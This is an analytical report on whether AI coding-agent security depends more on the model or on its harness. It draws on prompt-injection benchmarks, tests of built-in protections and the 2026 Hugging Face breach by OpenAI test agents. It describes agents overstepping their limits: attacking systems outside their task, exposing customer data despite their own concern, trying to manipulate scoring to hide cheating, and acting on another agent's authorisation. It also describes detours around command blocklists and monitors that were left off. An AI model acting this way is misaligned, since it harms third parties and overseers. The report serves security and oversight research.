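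NemoClaw's sandbox didn't help, probably because of how the tests measured success. A sandbox can stop a file from leaving the computer, but it can't stop the agent from copying a password into a report. For this kind of harm, Sonnet's behaviour mattered more than the sandbox. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or carried out destructive actions in these tests, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases.

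The deployment, which is separate from both the model and the harness, also had a large effect in a smaller test with Sonnet. In eight cases, the agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, it leaked 19. The model could no longer match the sender of the planted email to a colleague named in the workspace, which seems to have made it more likely to treat the email as suspicious. Few companies would remove everyone's name from their files.

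### Rankings that change with the harness

Unlike the earlier study, *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in every harness. It ran four models in OpenClaw, Nanobot and a third assistant, Hermes, and two more in OpenClaw only, for 14 combinations. Each combination went through 128 workflows three times. The workflows ranged from setting up the assistant to cleaning up after an attack, and each included an untrusted item with a harmful instruction. The table gives the attack success rates for the four models tested in all three assistants.

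| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but in OpenClaw it was about as safe as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and much less safe than MiniMax M3. Its rate in OpenClaw was more than four times its rate in Nanobot. Chance can't explain this change, because repeated runs of the same model and harness typically differed by only 2 to 4 points. Kimi K2.6 still had the highest rate in all three harnesses, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro was almost level with it in Hermes.

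The three harnesses may present the source of a text and the user's authority differently. In an example from Bai and colleagues, GLM-5.2 released newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request in Nanobot. They caution that such examples don't prove the cause. If this explanation is right, a harness can improve security just by changing what the model reads, as Copilot CLI's standing instructions did against one version of the attack on Opus.

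Recognising an attack wasn't enough to stop it. In OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of attacks succeeded. In some workflows for recovering from an attack, agents found the contaminated settings or passwords but didn't remove them all. A harness that blocked the risky action would have helped even when the model had noticed the danger.

An AI model, GPT-5.4, scored the runs, and on a sample of 360 its verdicts on attack success agreed with fixed, programmed checks 89.7% of the time. An error rate of roughly 10% makes a gap of a few points unreliable, but it can't plausibly account for a gap of 42 points. The choice of harnesses is a larger limitation for coding. All three are real products, but they are general assistants that handle messages, payments and other business tasks, so the rates may not apply to Codex or Claude Code.

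### V³AST-Bench and its capability twins

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test of coding agents. It covered 11 models, each run in up to five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, for a total of 51 combinations and 86,496 trials. The 212 risky tasks resembled everyday software work and averaged about 15 interactions between model and computer. Some contained a harmful request from the user, and others had text planted in project files, tool descriptions or command output.

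Each risky task has a "capability twin", a task with similar steps but no trap. In one risky task, the agent has to look up the number of errors in a service, and the lookup tool's description contains an instruction to attach the computer's private settings to the query. In the twin, the user openly asks the agent to attach a file of harmless sample settings. An agent that completes the twin can read settings, attach them and run the query, so if it leaves out the private settings in the risky task, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

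Feng and colleagues ran each task and its twin four times. They scored a risky task only if the agent completed its twin every time, and counted it as a failure if the agent caused harm in any of the four runs:

attack success rate = tasks with harm in at least one run ÷ tasks whose twin the agent always completed

Across all combinations, a single run caused harm 46.0% of the time. By the stricter measure, 55.0% of tasks had at least one harmful run in four. Programs checked for the harm itself, such as whether a fake secret had reached a server, so the scores didn't depend on another AI model's judgement.

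In Codex, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the ordinary work equally well, each completing 97.2% of the twins. But GPT-5.6 Sol was far more likely to do harm, with an attack success rate of 63.6%, compared with 24.3% for Qwen3.8-Max.

This result counts against the claim that capability is itself the danger. Every scored agent had the skill to do work like that in the risky task, but some used it safely much more often than others. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, caused the most harm, at a rate of at least 89% in every harness. Capability is necessary for the harm, since an agent can't leak a file unless it can send one, but it didn't determine how often these models caused harm. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the later training in which developers teach the basic model how to behave.

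The twins don't fully settle the question. The stronger models completed nearly all of them, so the scores can't show large differences in capability among those models. Spotting traps is also a capability, and the twins don't test it. Opus 4.8, for instance, restored an old software component and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether it met the project's security requirements. The benchmark also records only whether harm occurred, not how severe it was, and a more capable agent might do more damage when it fails.

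Two features of the study could affect its rankings. The researchers tried to make each task catch Qwen3.5-4B, so that model's very high rate is partly a result of the selection. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max had the lowest rate in three of the five harnesses. Automatic checks leave less room for favouritism in scoring, but Alibaba staff also helped design the tasks.

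Comparisons between generations of the same company's models partly avoid the second concern. Of the 719 pairs of task and harness that both models could handle, Opus 4.6 alone caused harm in 227 and Opus 4.8 alone in seven. The harnesses were the same, so the developer's changes to the model made a real difference. The improvement between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller, from 67.4% to 59.6% across harnesses.

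Feng and colleagues also report that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models. When they compared the same tasks across harnesses, weaker models tended to fail in all of them, while a stronger model might fail in one and not in another. The overall failure rates show this less clearly. Between the best and worst harness, the rate rose by 8.3 points for Qwen3.5-4B (from 89.4% to 97.7%) and by 7.8 points for Opus 4.8 (from 20.9% to 28.7%). But Opus 4.8's highest rate was 1.4 times its lowest, compared with only 1.1 times for Qwen3.5-4B, which failed so often in every harness that a worse one could add few failures.

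The harness's instructions can also lead a model to set aside its own safety concerns. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to make internal files available without a login. The model wrote that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited Codex's instruction to work without asking for approval, made the change and published it. In another run with the same harness, Kimi K3 interpreted the instruction as permission to work independently but not to ignore safety, and it stopped. The harness's wording encouraged the mistake but did not make it inevitable.

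### Comparing the two spreads

Feng and colleagues ran seven models in all five harnesses, so we can compare how much the model and the harness each change the result. The table gives the published attack success rates with plain averages added.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
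| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 46.9% | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| Average | 57.7% | 64.9% | 58.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% | 59.1% |

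The models' averages range from 25.0% to 94.4%, a spread of 69 points, compared with a spread of 8 points for the harnesses (56.6% to 64.9%). By this simple comparison, the model matters about eight times as much.

That comparison uses only the extremes and ignores how particular models and harnesses fit together. A fuller calculation treats each rate as the sum of four parts:

rate = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

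The model effect is the difference between the model's average and the overall average, and the harness effect is the same for the harness. The interaction is the actual rate minus the overall average and both effects. For GLM-5.3 in Codex, the overall average is 59.1%, the model effect is −11.5 points and the harness effect is +5.9 points, which add up to 53.4%. The actual rate is 77.0%, so the interaction is +23.6 points. GLM-5.3 is safer than average and Codex is slightly less safe, but the combination is far less safe than their separate effects would suggest.

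The model accounts for 92.5% of the total variation across the 35 rates, the harness for 1.4% and the interaction between them for 6.1%. The shares come from squaring each effect and summing over all the rates. They describe differences between averages over many tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.5% that Gringras found among single answers.

The result depends heavily on which models are included. Three of the seven had average rates above 70%, and a careful customer would probably not consider them. Without those three, the model's share falls to 52%, while the harness's rises to 17% and the interaction's to 31%. Leaving out only GLM-5.3 instead raises the model's share to 98%.

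For the four models and three assistants in HarnessRisk, the same calculation attributes 66% of the variation in rates to the model, 18.5% to the harness and 15.5% to their interaction. These percentages also depend on which harnesses are compared. The harness's share would be small if five similar harnesses were tested, and large if one harness blocked every dangerous command. Guo and colleagues found almost no difference between three products when they measured insecure code, which is another reason not to generalize these percentages to all coding agents.

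The effect of a harness may differ from model to model, and this interaction is a deeper problem than the choice of sample. Moving from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex raises GLM-5.3's rate by 48.6 points but lowers Qwen3.7-Max's by 5.2. GLM-5.3 is much safer than Qwen3.7-Max in Mini-SWE-agent but slightly less safe in Codex. How much risk Codex adds therefore depends on the model. In the invented example with two models and two harnesses, changing the harness reduced successful attacks by the same factor for both models, but in HarnessRisk, moving from OpenClaw to Nanobot divides GLM-5.2's rate by 4.3 and MiniMax M3's by only 1.2.

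Some apparent interaction is noise, so a study should also measure how much results vary when the same setup is run again. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this for ordinary coding ability and found that changing the harness altered about as many task results as rerunning the same one, with a few exceptions that depended on the model. In Feng and colleagues' study, a model's overall rate changed by roughly one point between repeated runs. The result for a single harness rests on fewer tasks and would vary more, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence, but GLM-5.3's 48.6-point change is far larger than the noise.

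Differences between harnesses can also come from settings that have little to do with security. Codex set GPT-5.6 Sol to low reasoning effort, while Claude Code set its models to high. In Mini-SWE-agent, the share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23% when Opus 4.8 could reason for longer, though another setting changed at the same time. The "harness effect" in the table therefore includes the effect of some choices about how to run the model.

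The published rates also help customers who are choosing between complete products. Attacks succeeded 63.6% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 20.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a gap of 42.7 percentage points. The gap was 29.7 to 32.8 points in the three harnesses where Feng and colleagues tested both models, so most of the difference remained when the harness was the same. The researchers didn't test Claude models in Codex or GPT models in Claude Code, because each harness discards records that the other company's models need to continue their reasoning.

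*HarnessSafe* (2026) includes an experiment with seven combinations of model and harness. Attacks succeeded 3.96% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.27% of the time against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Both the model and the harness differ, so this comparison can't show which one caused the gap. A separate experiment in the paper varies the model in Claude Code. Attack success rates depend on the set of attacks as much as on the agent, and the rates here are far below those in the other studies.

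### What the protections do when they are on

Feng and colleagues turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and both the approval prompts and the sandbox in Codex, so that agents could work without a person present. Their results therefore show how each harness influences the actions the model attempts, but not how well the harness blocks dangerous ones. The results probably understate how much the harness matters in a careful deployment.

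Zhu and colleagues ran the complementary experiment in HarnessSecurity-Bench. They used the same model, GLM-5.2, throughout and turned built-in protections on and off in six coding products, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The 23 tasks required ordinary programming work in projects that contained misleading or malicious material. In 2,500 trials, fixed checks recorded which parts of the legitimate work the agent completed and which harmful effects occurred. The table gives the results for products that could run with the protections both on and off.

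| Setting | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Useful work, off | Useful work, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action automatically | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Block network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Allow only listed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Forbid listed commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
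| Limit which files the agent can reach | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limit outside tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treat the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Filter planted instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Automatic approval is the only setting in the table that removes a protection. All the others reduced the harm, some of them greatly, with the same model. This is strong evidence for the system explanation, and it meets the condition that the agent must still be able to work. For example, forbidding certain commands nearly eliminated the harmful effects and slightly increased the useful work. Blocking the network was also effective, but it prevented agents from downloading components that the tasks required.

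The filter is the only protection in the table that tries to recognise planted instructions, and it had the least effect. It looks for telltale phrases and adds a warning, but many of the planted texts resembled ordinary project procedures. Only one product, gptme, could run both with and without the filter, so the result doesn't show how well filters work in general. The result is consistent with advice from David C of the National Cyber Security Centre to limit what a misled model can do.

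Protections with the same name worked very differently from product to product. Limiting the agent's access to files reduced harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. With automatic approval off, harmful effects occurred in 81.7% of checks in Codex and in none in Qwen Code, even though both used the same model and reviewer. The products probably sent different actions for review, and a user who sees only that prompts are on can't tell which ones.

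The approval figures also depend on the reviewer, another AI model (Qwen3.8-27B) that had fixed instructions and didn't get tired. A person who approved prompts as readily as Claude Code's users do might have let through nearly as much harm as automatic approval did.

Most protections were tested on only two tasks, each repeated ten times in every product and setting. The repetitions help measure how consistently an agent behaves on those tasks, but not how well the protection would work on others. The tasks also differed between protections, so the table can't be used to rank network blocking against command lists. GLM-5.2 is a questionable choice as the only model because its attack success changed most between harnesses in Bai and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues also found that the best safeguards differ between models, so some of these effects might be smaller or larger with another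 model.

Fixed attacks also make some protections look stronger than they are. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a forbidden checking program, and the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list of allowed commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an automated search for such detours that could get around 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands, depending on the kind of detour. The near-perfect result for forbidden commands in the table therefore probably overstates how well such lists would stop a determined attacker. Rashidi also notes that researchers almost never compare sandboxes and permission systems in the same test.

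A protection that works in a test helps customers only if it is on. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security features (the nine in the table plus activity logs) in 40 coding products as of August 2026. Of the 400 pairs of product and feature, they confirmed that the product had the feature in 205 and lacked it in 83, and they couldn't determine the other 112. They report that 109 of the 205 features are off unless the user turns them on, which makes poor defaults seem widespread.

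The count makes the default settings look worse than they are. It includes 26 products in which automatic approval is off by default, which is the safer choice, and 30 with an optional read-only mode, which would be a poor default because an agent that can't change files is of little use. Without these two features, 53 of the remaining 144 protections, or 37%, are off by default. Whether that is too many depends on which protections they are. For instance, activity logs are on by default in 20 of the 22 products that have them, but they help investigators after an attack and don't prevent one.

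Customers often can't find out which protections a commercial product has if its code isn't public. Zhu and colleagues couldn't determine the status of 69 of the 130 features they looked for in 13 such products, including whether any of the products filters planted instructions. A protection may exist without being documented, but customers can't rely on it unless they know that it exists and what it covers.

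## The dispute over the test incidents of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reached external computer systems during security tests. The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents, looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an outside investigation cited by Tech Policy Press.

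These agents' developers had asked them to find and exploit security flaws, which isn't a coding assistant's job, and had often relaxed the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A finding about them doesn't automatically apply to an agent that is repairing a failing test. But the incidents led to a public argument over whether to blame the model or the system around it. OpenAI also published excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, a kind of evidence missing from the public accounts of the AWS outage and the PocketOS deletion.

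### Missing precautions

Many security practitioners think the developers neglected basic precautions. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues that if safety depends entirely on the test environment containing the model, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Aviv Nahum of Above Security blames "preventable security mistakes". Anthropic's case fits this description well. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left three of its models with internet access, which a connection check before the test could have revealed.

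Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, doubts that such escapes are new. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, he recalls that a prototype of his company's agent left a co-founder's home network in 2019 and began scanning other systems. If a much weaker agent could do that, an escape isn't by itself a sign of new abilities or dangerous aims. But the 2019 escape depended on a misconfigured firewall, so it is poor evidence that careful configuration would have stopped OpenAI's agents, which found previously unknown flaws.

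OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the practitioners better evidence. The company admits that it hadn't extended the safeguards for its public products to these tests. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because by then the company had used the incident to improve its monitoring methods.

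An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on, which no improvement to the model would have fixed.

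After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. Using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model, though standing instructions work by changing what the model attempts. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate; if it was 20%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or two runs in every 1,000. Two such runs might be enough to cause another incident, because the agents in July shared their discoveries with one another.

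### Aims that a stronger sandbox leaves unchanged

Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI models pursue the goals that people intend, think the security explanation leaves out the main problem, which is that the agents were trying to get out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this case at length in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. He welcomes better sandboxes and monitoring, and agrees that people should ask why OpenAI didn't cut the test computers off from every network. (He thinks the reason was cost.) But he argues that repairing a sandbox doesn't remove the tendency to break out of it, and that later models will be better at finding the remaining gaps.

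Mowshowitz also rejects the defence that the models were only following OpenAI's instruction to hack. OpenAI had given them a particular target, and they attacked a different company. He compares this to telling someone to make money and then learning that they robbed banks.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with her colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls only securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and may have the same motivations. She was surprised by how much attention the agents gave to the scoring system after finding the answers. They tried to understand and manipulate it to avoid being caught cheating.

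According to OpenAI, some agents kept breaking into systems for days because they had read a public description of the test and believed that the scoring would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the continued break-ins could not have improved their scores. Weak security made the break-ins possible but does not explain why the agents continued.

The disagreement is partly about which of two factors to reduce:

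P(breach) = P(the model attempts it) × P(the attempt succeeds)

Practitioners mostly want to make breach attempts less likely to succeed, while alignment researchers mostly want models to make fewer of them. If a model attempts a breach in 10% of tests and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there will be a breach in one test out of 10,000. If its successor makes as many attempts but one in ten succeeds, there will be a breach in one test out of 100. To return to the old rate, the developer must make the attempts either a hundred times less likely to escape the sandbox or a hundred times rarer.

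The first factor may not be small. Mowshowitz cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. In at least half of its attempts, Sol noticed the constraint it was violating. Cheating includes much more than breaking into other companies, but its most common form in two earlier OpenAI models was attacking a system other than the target.

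It is less clear whether attempts become more common as models improve. OpenAI found that complex cheating increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident, and that the training had rewarded it. This suggests that the cause is what developers reward rather than capability itself. Claude Opus 4.8 also did far less harm than Opus 4.6 in the coding tests by Feng and colleagues, so a more capable model can behave better. Mowshowitz would agree that developers should intervene in training, but he thinks nobody knows how to fix it.

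The investigation also has limits. The three researchers had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. Axios reports that the researchers don't believe this agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

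Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued in 2024 that AI safety is not a model property, responded to the incidents in their September 2026 essay. They agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they don't think companies can secure agents just by applying 30-year-old methods, because controls will have to improve as agents do. They recommend research into better controls, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools.

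They share the alignment researchers' sense of urgency, but expect additional money and effort to achieve more in control than in alignment. Control means preventing an agent from doing harm, whatever it is trying to do. They also reject the assumption that an out-of-control agent is inherently catastrophic. They would identify specific dangers and defend against each, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out on their own.

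They are somewhat reassured that the incidents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects that for each incident like this one there are many in which an AI hacks something inside its own company and the public never hears about it. The public record can't settle this disagreement, because it would mostly contain incidents involving clumsy agents even if others had successfully hidden their actions.

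Kapoor and Narayanan also list mistakes in their earlier work. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company develops and tests a model, before wide release. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field, such as cybersecurity, because its abilities are so uneven.

The second admission is a problem for their preferred remedy, because controls don't work if companies leave them off. This is presumably why they put so much weight on standards for how AI companies run themselves, and it helps explain why they want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

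Which liability rule is appropriate depends partly on who is right about the cause. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. If the practitioners are right, the narrower rule would cover the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI left out precautions it already had. If Cotra is right, a company may one day take every reasonable precaution and still lose control of an agent, and the victim would get nothing under the narrower rule. Mowshowitz favours some form of no-fault system in which the user, the developer or both would pay.

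### A mistaken belief and a disregarded limit

The models in the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents appear to have understood their situations differently. According to *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's model believed it was in an isolated exercise and treated real systems as part of it. OpenAI's model seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. The article recommends controlling what agents can reach as the remedy for both, which is sensible, but the two incidents provide different evidence about the models.

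A model that attacks a real company because it was given false information that the company is a practice target is doing what the tester asked. The people who set up the exercise supplied that information, so the failure is mostly in the system. A similar case is an agent that empties a live database because the settings file describes it as a test copy.

Even so, the mistake doesn't rule out a fault in the model. Axios reports that Anthropic's models stole login credentials and uploaded malware to legitimate code repositories. Real systems usually contain signs that they are real, such as other people's recent work, and a careful human tester would stop and ask. As with the PocketOS deletion, an investigator could measure the effect of the false belief by rerunning the test with an added line saying that the systems are real. A coding agent that tends to assume a doubtful target is only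 for practice would also be dangerous, because programmers often keep test copies next to live systems.

Extra information is less likely to help when a model recognises the limit and continues anyway. In one excerpt that OpenAI published, an agent describes its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then weighs that against its goal of finding a solution. This is evidence of a fault in the model's propensity, and it is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because it was written during the attack.

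In other excerpts, however, some agents read about the attack and declined to join, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the activity came from one model, so copies of it probably behaved in both ways. If so, it is more accurate to say that the model disregards limits some fraction of the time than that it has a fixed aim of getting past them.

Another agent paused because its task didn't cover real systems. A second agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. This looks more like susceptibility, with the instruction coming from another agent instead of an outsider. A harness that kept the agents apart, as OpenAI had intended, would have prevented it. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, so it is treating this as a problem with the model too.

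*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the question of whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. OpenAI's excerpts offer a little evidence. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner, flagged this as an ethical concern and asked the other agents for consent, which was refused. This one exchange doesn't show how the agents would usually have decided. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) mentions findings that other agents did try to manipulate real people without being told to.

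The relaxed safeguards also make the excerpts harder to interpret. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and a model with its normal refusals might have stopped earlier. But being willing to hack is different from being willing to exceed the task, just as a good professional tester will break into a client's systems but not into anyone else's.

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes experiments to find out what the model understood. In one, researchers would tell the model that OpenAI staff will be watching its progress closely. If it then misbehaved less, that would be evidence that it knew they would disapprove. But any reminder about staff might make a model more cautious, so the experiment would be more convincing with a comparison group that received an equally serious reminder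 without any mention of being watched. In another experiment, researchers would train the model on invented documents about a new law, under which hacking an outside company could lead to an investigation and the model's deletion. If it still attacked, the threat of consequences probably wouldn't restrain it.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, still thinks the company regards the problem as "mostly prosaic". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, had the opposite complaint, that the first announcement seemed to blame the model. OpenAI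 trained the model, built the test environment and ran the test, so it is responsible under either explanation.

### From test agents to coding assistants

The rate of misbehaviour in these tests is a poor guide to the rate in everyday products. Most companies don't ask an agent to hack anything, and their agents run with the normal safeguards. The agents behind the Hugging Face incident also used exceptionally high reasoning effort. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests the same model would behave much better in a finished product.

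The agents' persistence on tasks they couldn't complete is more relevant. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort.

Programmers also set impossible tasks, usually without realising it. A test may fail because the test is wrong, or because a password has expired and only a colleague can renew it. The agent at PocketOS met such an obstacle and used a credential from outside its task, though nobody had relaxed its safeguards for an experiment.

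Milder incidents have been reported in ordinary use, outside security tests, though the evidence is anecdotal. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked GPT-5.6 Sol which comics in an online archive would suit children. The model got around the site's measures against automated visitors, copied the archive and sorted 7,000 comics. In Australia, according to Axios, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

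Mowshowitz also describes an earlier OpenAI disclosure about a model that the company's staff were using for research. The model repeatedly tried to escape sandboxes and get around restrictions, and OpenAI took it offline while developing further safeguards. This case is closer to a coding agent's normal work than the hacking tests are, though the model was a research version that customers couldn't use.

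Practitioners have drawn lessons from the incidents without settling the dispute. Axios reports that Antani and Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, advise companies to treat agents like insiders who might do harm, by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do. Peña's experience supports both explanations, since his company had to add guardrails and rules of engagement to an agent he calls "relentless". Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that customers can't expect AI companies to police their agents in the way every organisation wants. A customer's own precautions may matter more with stronger models, if Feng and colleagues are right that the choice of harness affects those models more.

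### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At least two OpenAI release decisions help to separate a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). In August 2026, according to Axios, the company slowed the release of its Astra model because internal tests had found "critical" cyber capabilities. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of how the model behaved. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

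OpenAI shelved the model rather than release it with tighter restrictions, which suggests it did not think the harness could fully compensate for this behaviour. Because shelving a finished model is expensive, the decision is better evidence of the company's beliefs than a press statement would be. It fits the alignment researchers' view that some faults need to be fixed in the model.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that the model would have done much harm in a careful deployment. OpenAI was under close scrutiny after July and had good reason to avoid another incident, even an unlikely one. It may also have had a commercial reason, because customers don't want an agent that ignores the limits of its task. A more direct test would be to run the shelved model and its predecessor on the same coding tasks in Codex, with the normal safeguards on, and count how often each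 went beyond what the user had authorised.
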